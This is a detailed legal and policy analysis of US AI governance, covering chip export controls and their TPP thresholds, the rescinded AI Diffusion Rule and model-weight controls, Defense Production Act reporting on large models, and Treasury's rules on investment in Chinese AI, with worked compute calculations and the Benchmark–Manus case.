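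Multiplying a chip's speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The first figure times 16 and the second times 8 both give about 15,800. BIS uses the speed for ordinary calculations, not the doubled figures that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

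The table applies the formula to the data-center versions of five Nvidia chips, using their 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP (speed × 8) | Connection speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 4,800 line in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
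| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, slowing their connections to 400 gigabytes per second without reducing their computing power. The A800 still exceeded the 4,800 threshold for computing power, and the H800 exceeded it more than threefold, but BIS could control neither because the rule covered only chips that met both its computing-power and connection-speed conditions. Slower connections hinder training when thousands of chips work together on one model, though engineers can partly work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

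### The October 2023 revision

BIS dropped the connection-speed condition in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. Exporting a chip to China now required a license if its TPP was 4,800 or more, regardless of its connection speed. BIS gave companies about a month to adjust, but within a week it told Nvidia that the requirement applied to its data-center chips immediately.

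Officials also expected designers to respond with smaller chips that customers could combine in larger numbers, so they added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 fell under the strictest control if its density was at least 5.92. Companies could sometimes export chips in a less powerful band after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an answer. This lower band began at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2.

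In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by the H100's area of about 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore fell outside the lower band as well, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a license until April 2025, when BIS started to require one. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it is much better at running a finished model, which often depends on memory speed, than at training a new one.

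Any published numerical limit will lead to some redesign, which does not necessarily mean the limit has failed. A limit that makes a company cut a chip's computing power to 15% of the original has had a real effect. The A800 was a worse result for BIS because Nvidia kept all the computing power the rule was supposed to restrict. The H20 exposed a different weakness, since TPP does not measure memory.

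In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the chip license requirement to several dozen more countries, including some in the Middle East, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The revision did not cover rented computing, so a Chinese company could still pay for time on restricted chips in a data center abroad. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* quotes a 2023 BIS statement that the agency was "concerned" about this and was still considering a response.

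### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations. BIS aimed to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep most of the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

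Lawyers and analysts describe the result as three tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan, which could receive chips without a license. The third was countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and license applications for exports to them faced a presumption of denial.

Most countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in the second tier. BIS would presume approval for these countries until the chips sent there reached a fixed total, and then refuse further applications. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the total as 790 million TPP for each country between 2025 and 2027. That is equivalent to 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. Chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward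 the total.

Small orders did not count either, and companies with BIS approval could build data centers outside the national totals. In return, they had to accept the security requirements and limits on location summarized in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An American cloud company with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and partner countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any other single country, so a company with a million such chips could put up to 70,000 in India.

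### The first control on model weights

The same rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, under the code 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

The control did not apply to weights that a developer had published. It also did not apply to closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). If the most advanced open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would need no license, because an adversary could download the stronger one. This exemption is sensible with regard to secrecy, but it also means that a foreign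 company could free American models from the control by publishing a better model.

An exception allowed companies from the US and partner countries to move their own weights to servers in most of the world, subject to security conditions. Companies from second-tier countries generally needed a license. The control also covered some models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

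BIS also tried to use the control on model weights to regulate rented computing. Renting out a chip is not an export, but if a Chinese customer trained a large model on rented chips, the weights would be a controlled item, and sending them to China would be an export. According to *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rule created a presumption that some rentals would lead to an unauthorized export of this kind.

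These export controls did not restrict what a developer could do within the United States. An American company could train a model of any size and release it to the public without safety testing or a license. It could also publish the model's weights, which would then no longer be subject to the control.

### Whether BIS really withdrew the rule

BIS stopped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not formally withdraw it until November 19, 2026. The rule remained legally in force for those eighteen months, but nobody enforced it.

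On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced its rescission in a press release and said it had told officials not to enforce it. The release caused confusion about the rule's status because the web version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) told clients that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had rescinded the rule. But an agency normally has to publish a new rule in the Federal Register to remove an old one, and BIS had not done so. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the status of the control on model weights.

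GAO took up the question at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued that May, GAO found that the rule was still in effect, and Commerce agreed that it remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a new rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency rules. It also largely keeps courts out of disputes about compliance, so the decision put little direct pressure on Commerce.

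Exporters faced a small risk that a later administration could penalize them for ignoring a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. Reliance on the government's announcement would be a good defense, but Pillsbury advised clients to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The weights control may also have affected foreign investment. Some CFIUS filing requirements depend on whether BIS lists a company's technology, so a developer with a large closed model could not be sure that it was exempt.

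The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the doubt with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the rule and stated that it "has never been enforced". BIS removed the listing for model weights. It kept a few parts of the rule, including the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that make and package chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

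### Public comment after the decision

BIS issued the 2022 and 2023 chip rules and the AI Diffusion Rule as interim final rules, which become binding before the agency asks for comments. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act means BIS usually does not have to ask for comments at all. BIS still relies on that exemption, for example in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

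BIS told GAO that it used interim final rules partly to prevent stockpiling. If BIS had proposed the 2022 rule and spent a year collecting comments, Chinese companies could have used that year to buy A100s. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's antitrust regulator had required Nvidia in 2020 to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of chips, which would have made stockpiling easier.

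Comments had some effect. BIS answered some comments on the 2022 rule when it revised the rule a year later, and some on the 2023 rules in April 2024. It refined definitions after companies complained that parts of the rules were unclear, but companies had to comply with the unclear version in the meantime. The early secrecy was also a disadvantage for BIS, since outside engineers might have pointed out that Nvidia could avoid the 2022 rule by slowing a connection. BIS consulted other agencies and a technical committee that included industry representatives, but the rule still had this loophole.

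The stockpiling argument was weaker for the AI Diffusion Rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) delayed most of the requirements for 120 days, which gave buyers time to stock up. Those requirements were due to apply on May 15, 2025, the same day comments were due. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained the delay by citing ECRA's demand for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". Commerce abandoned the rule before the comment period closed.

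### How well the controls fit ECRA

Congress wrote ECRA partly to keep American technology from strengthening the armed forces of hostile countries. It also declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. The 2022 and 2023 chip rules fit the first aim well, because the same chip can train a chatbot or help simulate a nuclear explosion, and customs officers can stop a physical product. BIS also corrected the 2022 rule within a year, which Congress could hardly have done by amending a statute.

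Critics can point to other parts of the same law, ECRA. Its statement of policy says the president should use export controls only as far as necessary and after considering their effect on the American economy. Congress also stated that controls work best when other countries adopt them too, and the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chip-making machines. But some critics argue that cutting off Chinese buyers costs American companies revenue and gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

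The strength of that last objection depends on what China would have done without the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, so the controls did not create that ambition. They may still have helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, because a company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to accept a weaker domestic one. Supporters of the controls reply that selling advanced chips to China gives it what its own industry cannot yet supply.

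The AI Diffusion Rule was harder to justify because its national caps also restricted honest buyers in countries such as Switzerland, which is not a military threat to the United States. BIS did have evidence that chips reached China through third countries, and a limit on large shipments would make that more difficult. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the framework "sweeping" and "interventionist", since it governed how many chips countries could buy, where they could put them and how they had to guard them. ECRA's language about technological leadership is broad enough to support either such a rule or the opposite policy, since a foreign customer who cannot buy American chips may turn to a Chinese supplier.

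BIS used the leadership argument to justify both adopting the rule and ending it. In January 2025 it found the rule necessary for national security and American leadership in AI. In May Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to protect American dominance by ending it. ECRA's exemption prevented companies from challenging the reasons for either decision under the APA, and the policy change depended on a new president taking office.

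## Reporting on large AI models under the Defense Production Act, October 2023 to January 2025

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted what American companies could sell abroad, but gave officials no information about what those companies were training at home. President Biden used the DPA to get that information through Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023. The order ran to almost 20,000 words, making it the third-longest in history by the count in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). Much of it asked agencies to write guidance and reports or to start projects, but Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make private companies report on their largest models.

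### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) lists what they had to tell the government "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from attack
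- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response

Any company, organization or individual that acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had a separate duty to report the cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

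The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and many possible uses. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests.

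The order did not clearly require companies to test their models, although both opponents and supporters sometimes described it as a testing requirement. Twenty state attorneys general, whose letter Chilson quotes, read it that way. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies then had to report how their models performed in tests based on that guidance. Until NIST finished, a company had to report only the tests it "has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests could apparently comply by reporting that it had none.

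### The thresholds in numbers

The order relied on training compute until Commerce set its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. A computing cluster was reportable if its machines were in one data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

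Suppose a company trains a model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40% of that speed. The calculation is:

16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (6.3 × 10^18) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 183 days

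The company would need six months to pass the reporting threshold. If it stopped after five months, it would not have to report the very large model it had trained. The same chips would pass the biological threshold in under four and a half hours, and a laboratory with only 100 H100s could pass it in about 29 days.

The cluster threshold is based on theoretical maximum capacity, so utilization does not affect it. At 989 trillion operations per second each, about 101,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10^20. The 16,000-chip cluster has less than a sixth of that capacity, so its owner could train a reportable model on a cluster it did not have to report. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold could train a model with 10^26 operations in 29 days.

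The order did not specify which kind of arithmetic to count. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so counting 8-bit operations would lower the reporting threshold to about 50,500 chips. Using the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros would halve it again. An owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore reasonably argue that it had to report them or that it did not.

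### The January survey and the September proposal

The order gave Commerce 90 days, and BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024, day 88. It could move that quickly without first writing a regulation because section 4555 lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Three days later the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share their safety test results, but it did not name the companies. Bullock and colleagues found that by July 2024 Commerce had published almost nothing about the requirement beyond what was in the order.

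The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called this survey a pilot. In September it proposed a regular reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). It gave the public 30 days to comment, the minimum under the DPA.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October to say whether it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, seven days to answer any request for clarification, and 14 days to complete an incomplete response. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop writing to BIS.

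BIS also changed the technical conditions:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| **Biological models** | More than 10^23 operations | Moved to a separate survey |
| **Cluster speed** | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without the doubled speeds for data with many zeros |
| **Cluster connections** | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no mention of one data center |
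| **Timing** | "Ongoing" | Quarterly |

BIS dropped the words about a single data center, which probably would have let it cover a company that joined several buildings into one cluster. It also counted each multiply-and-add step as two operations, as manufacturers do, but it still did not say whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit speeds.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. Most of the early reports must therefore have concerned plans, clusters and models still in training. BIS estimated that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

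Under quarterly reporting, BIS might not learn of a fast project until training had ended. A company could file on April 15, decide a week later to train a new model, and train it through June on a cluster at the threshold. Training would end about two weeks before the next filing date, July 15, and BIS might not get answers to its questions until late August. This would be unusual, because companies usually plan such expensive projects further ahead. But the proposal did not require a company to wait for BIS before training or releasing a model.

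Some commenters wanted the proposal to go further. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to make companies disclose unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovering it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that the reports would continue indefinitely and put companies' secrets at risk.

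### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

BIS limited its proposal to US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, American organizations and anyone located in the country. A foreign developer that rented American servers from abroad would not have had to report. Biden's order dealt with such customers separately, under IEEPA.

IEEPA requires a national emergency, and Biden used the one President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. The White House (2023) notified Congress of the new steps on the day Biden signed the order. Section 4.2 told Commerce to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their servers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Cloud companies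 would also have to cut off foreign resellers who did not supply the same information about their own customers.

This last requirement probably explains why the administration did not use the DPA again. Section 4555 lets the government demand information, but not forbid a company to do business with a reseller. IEEPA allows such a ban and carries far higher penalties.

Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes two duties, to report on AI training and to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do. The verification duty came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, the day before he left office. According to Steptoe's note to clients, *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, the proposal imposed no immediate obligations,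 and comments were due by April 29.

Commerce also postponed deciding how large a model had to be before it was reportable. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. The order's temporary definition for foreign customers' models was narrower than the one for American developers, because it required both 10^26 operations and a cluster at the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer who spent six months training a model on 16,000 H100s in a smaller data center would have met only the first condition.

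Commerce had completed neither rule when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The cloud rule was still a proposal in March 2025, when the AGORA database of AI laws last collected a copy for its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule's identity checks rested partly on an order Trump had issued in 2021, so they did not depend entirely on Biden's revoked order.

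### Whether the DPA allowed the reports

Section 4.2 cited the DPA without saying which part authorized the reports. Lawyers quickly concluded that the authority came from section 4555 of the U.S. Code, since the order and the statute use nearly the same words for what companies must provide. Section 4555 lets the president decide, "in his discretion", what information is needed to carry out or enforce the DPA, and demand it from "any person". In 2003 Congress added a sentence stating that this authority includes industry studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defense.

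The government gave its full reasoning only in the September 2024 proposal, more than ten months after the order. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, so that it could step in if there were too few. The government also had to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the models, and whether they were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident. Finally, it had to prepare defense companies for adversaries who used the same models to develop weapons.

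Officials presented the reports as an extension of routine work. The Bureau of Industry and Security has completed more than 60 surveys of defense-related industries since 1986, according to a notice it sends to survey respondents. Alan Estevez, who ran the agency, cited this history in its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

Republican politicians objected within weeks of the order. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) covered a December hearing at which Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the order was moving the country toward "a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce official, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan described the text correctly, since section 4.2 did not let the government approve or reject a model. But McMorris Rodgers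 was objecting partly to what the reports might lead to, and a government that collects safety results every quarter will eventually want to act on them.

Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, set out the legal case against the order in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024. Chilson argued that Congress passed the DPA to increase production for defense, and that the industry surveys exist to show where the government should pay for more capacity, but that Biden used the law to examine the quality of commercial products, including those of companies with no government contracts. Chilson added that the DPA was an emergency law and that there was no emergency or shortage, since the order described AI as advancing rapidly. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills at the time, and Chilson thought the president should not preempt it.

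Several of these arguments have little support in section 4555. The section does not mention an emergency, and the DPA's declaration of policy refers to meeting defense needs in peacetime. It covers "any person", so it does not require a government contract. The president must find a shortfall before subsidizing production under Title III, but it would be odd to require proof of a shortage before the government could send a survey to look for one. Pending bills also do not suspend a power that Congress has already granted.

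The distinction between production and safety is more serious, but hard to maintain in practice. An army cannot use a missile that explodes in its launcher, so a study of industrial capability would naturally cover reliability. Bullock and colleagues compare safety testing to any other stage of a sophisticated manufacturing process. They also note that a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17 military transport plane devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical and cyber security. That precedent supports the questions about how companies protected their model weights. It gives less support to questions about whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, because those concern harm to the public rather than the performance of something the military buys.

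The DPA's definition of national defense supports the government's case. It includes protecting critical infrastructure, which the DPA defines as systems so vital that their loss would damage national security, including "national economic security and national public health or safety". The order's definition of a dual-use model uses almost the same phrase, and its drafters may have chosen it for that reason. A model that can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software is clearly relevant to protecting infrastructure. The government could link biological weapons to homeland security, which is also part of the definition.

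Mehra (2025) made a more careful version of the critics' argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra accepted that section 4555 uses broad language but stressed that the information must serve the "enforcement or administration" of the DPA. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about federal purchasing, the appeals court in Washington looked for a clear connection, or "nexus", between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra doubted that Biden's order would pass this test, because it referred to discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs.

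But those concerns appear in the order's opening sections, and companies did not have to report on any of them under section 4.2. Mehra also thought a president could lawfully use the DPA to make developers evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks by adversaries, which would be far more intrusive than requiring a quarterly report. The disagreement was therefore largely about how the president had justified the reports. BIS's four reasons would probably have satisfied the nexus test, although a court might have been suspicious of how late they appeared.

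Mehra also raised the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting powers of great economic or political significance. The economic part of this argument was weak. Even at $500 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated for the whole industry would cost $2.5 million, less than a large developer might spend on a few minor experiments. BIS may have underestimated the work, and Mehra feared that compliance would also delay products, but the order did not require any delay.

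The government's legal case was weakest for requiring reports without an end date. Earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment, as Bullock and colleagues note, while Biden's order created something closer to permanent supervision. The 2003 sentence authorizes "studies", a word that suggests work with an end. The older part of section 4555 lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as are needed to administer the DPA, which can easily cover repeated filings. But the section also requires officials to define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry before they begin. BIS's proposal included a catch-all question about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and a company could have argued that this question had no defined scope.

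The government had the better reading of the statute on whether it could conduct a survey, and a good but less certain case for requiring permanent quarterly reports. The phrase "in his discretion" would have made judges reluctant to second-guess the president on what information he needed.

### Why no court decided the question

No company had sued by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and no court ruled on the reporting requirement before Trump revoked the order. The loudest critics, advocacy groups and state attorneys general, had no obvious way to sue, because courts hear challenges only from those a requirement harms and these critics did not train models above the threshold. The few companies that did were wealthy, and filling in a survey was easier for them than fighting the agency that also decides their export licenses.

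The September proposal would have been hard to challenge because it was not final. After a final rule, a company could have sued under the APA and asked a judge to examine BIS's reasons, since the DPA's exemption does not cover judicial review. A company could also have refused to answer the January survey and waited for the government to take it to court, but no such refusal became public.

The one lawsuit about section 4.2 that received some attention sought government records and did not challenge the section's legality. On January 26, 2024, the day BIS sent its survey, Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced that its foundation had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records showing why the administration had invoked the DPA. The foundation had requested them in November and received no response.

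### What officials could do with the reports

Under the DPA, the government received mandatory reports from the leading developers less than three months after Biden asked for them. Congress would almost certainly have taken longer to pass a bill, and companies could have declined to join a voluntary program. Under section 4556 of the U.S. Code, the government could also ask a federal court to order compliance.

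Section 4555 gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) little power beyond collecting information. If a developer reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, BIS could ask follow-up questions and warn other agencies, but it could not use section 4555 to make the developer fix the model, test it again or postpone its release. BIS wrote that the reports would help it judge whether action was needed to "ensure that adequate safeguards are in place" against theft and misuse, but it identified no power to impose safeguards. The reporting scheme did not rely on the DPA's separate power to compel contracts. An export control could have kept the model's weights from going abroad, but it would not have stopped a release in the United States.

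The public could not act on the reports either, because BIS planned to treat every submission as confidential under section 4555. BIS publishes only combined results from its industry surveys and does not name the participants. With at most 15 companies reporting, even combined results might have exposed one company's plans. Confidentiality probably made developers more willing to be frank about their models' dangers, but independent researchers could not check a company's tests, and customers could not learn that a model had done badly in them.

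Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left section 4555 and the older delegation to Commerce in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security still cites the same power on its website as the basis for mandatory industry surveys. A president could therefore restart reporting on AI models without a new law, as long as the DPA remains in force. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 included some tasks that resembled those in Biden's order but made the review of new models voluntary.

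## Limits on US investment in Chinese AI, August 2023 to 2026

President Trump ended Biden's reporting duty but kept another Biden AI measure, a program that restricts American investment in Chinese technology companies. Congress has since given the program its own statute, which it never did for the reporting duty.

Until 2025 an American venture fund could usually finance a Chinese AI developer without telling the government. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, so it has no authority over American investment abroad. Export controls cover goods, software and technology, and sending money to a Chinese company exports none of these. Investors also tend to bring "intangible benefits", which the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) says include prestige, management help, and access to talent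 and further financing. An investor who introduces a Chinese founder to good engineers, for example, has probably not released any controlled technology.

### Executive Order 14105 and the Treasury rule

Biden created the program through Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023. He declared a national emergency under IEEPA over the efforts of "countries of concern" to develop technology for military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber purposes. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

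The order told Treasury to write investment restrictions after taking public comment, a step that agencies acting under IEEPA usually skip. Treasury received 60 letters on an outline and more than 40 on a draft. No restrictions applied until its rule (31 C.F.R. part 850) took effect on January 2, 2025, almost 17 months after Biden declared the emergency. The rule did not apply to deals completed before that date, as LexBlog notes, so investors had plenty of time to close deals it would have covered. Treasury evidently worried less about investors rushing to close deals than BIS did about chip stockpiling.

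The rule binds "US persons", much the same group as in BIS's reporting proposal, including Americans living abroad and the foreign branches of American companies. US persons must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments. An American executive at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct such an investment.

Covered transactions include buying shares in a private company, making some loans that convert into shares, forming a joint venture, building a new operation in China, and joining certain foreign investment funds as a passive partner. Publicly traded shares are generally exempt if the buyer gets only ordinary minority shareholder rights. An American can therefore buy a Chinese AI developer's shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Such a purchase brings the developer little of the personal help that worried Treasury.

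Whether an investor must notify Treasury or is barred from investing depends on what the Chinese company develops. The table lists the AI criteria for each rule. Most appear in a chart by the law firm Pillsbury, and National Law Review confirms the lowest compute threshold.

| | Investor must notify Treasury | Investment banned |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences |
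| **Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use** | System designed for such a use among others | System designed only for such a use, or that the developer intends for one |
| **Other uses** | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | None |

The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's reporting order, but it was still too high to cover DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion weights on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If compute were the only test, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek as long as it notified Treasury.

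### An example: a venture fund and a Shanghai developer

Suppose a California fund wants to pay $30 million for 8% of a private Shanghai company that makes a chatbot. The fund is a US person, the company is Chinese, and buying private shares is a covered transaction. The fund then has to find out:

- how many weights and training tokens the company's models use, including models still in development
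- whether any model trained mainly on biological data
- whether the company designed its systems for the army, the police or any other listed use, or intends to sell them for one

The company replies that its current model has 30 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 operations, so the fund may invest but must notify Treasury.

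The founders then mention a successor with 200 billion weights. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If engineers are already designing it, the fund should probably treat the investment as banned, because the rule counts design as part of developing a system. If the founders only hope to build it in some later year, the fund has a better argument for going ahead.

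The fund cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because the rule treats it as knowing a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, or could have discovered it through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". Treasury considers what the investor asked, what contractual promises it sought, which databases it checked and whether it ignored warning signs. The fund should therefore save its questions, the company's answers and its own compute estimate.

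The fund has 30 days after closing to send Treasury a notice describing itself, the deal, the company and the technology, and it must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If the fund learns a year later that the company was already building a surveillance system when the deal closed, it has another 30 days to report that. If the fund violates the rules, Treasury could seek a civil fine of twice the value of the deal, in this case $60 million, and force the fund to sell its shares.

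Treasury does not clear deals in advance, and the rule did not let investors ask for an advisory opinion, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) pointed out. Investors can seek a national interest exemption, but otherwise they must judge for themselves whether the rule allows a deal. If a deal is notifiable, Treasury may learn of it only after the company has the money.

### Benchmark's investment in Manus

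The best-known test of the rule began within months. Manus, a start-up founded in China, released an AI agent in March 2025 that could carry out long tasks such as building an app. In April it raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, according to Caixin Global (2026). Benchmark did not notify Treasury. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that after other American investors publicly criticized the deal, Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rule covered it and, if not, why.

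Benchmark's lawyers had given it two reasons not to file. They said Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it was not developing its own AI. They also said Manus was not really Chinese, because its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in several countries.

The wrapper argument is hard to reconcile with the text of the rule. The definition of an AI system, in CustomsMobile's online copy of *§ 850.202*, includes any software or tool "that operates in whole or in part using" a model. Manus also fine-tuned some of the models it used. The rule exempts companies that fine-tune someone else's model only for internal, non-commercial purposes, but Manus sold its product. Benchmark could still argue that Manus had not developed a system above a compute threshold, since other companies had done nearly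 all the training. The rule does not specify whether a wrapper's compute includes the compute used to train the underlying model. If it does, the rule would bar American investors from funding almost any agent that runs on a leading model.

The Cayman argument depends on facts that never became public. The rule treats a company as Chinese, wherever it is incorporated, if its principal place of business is in China or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. Manus moved its team to Singapore by July 2025, and Fortune (2026) suggested that American scrutiny may have been a reason. The move should not have affected the legality of an investment made in April.

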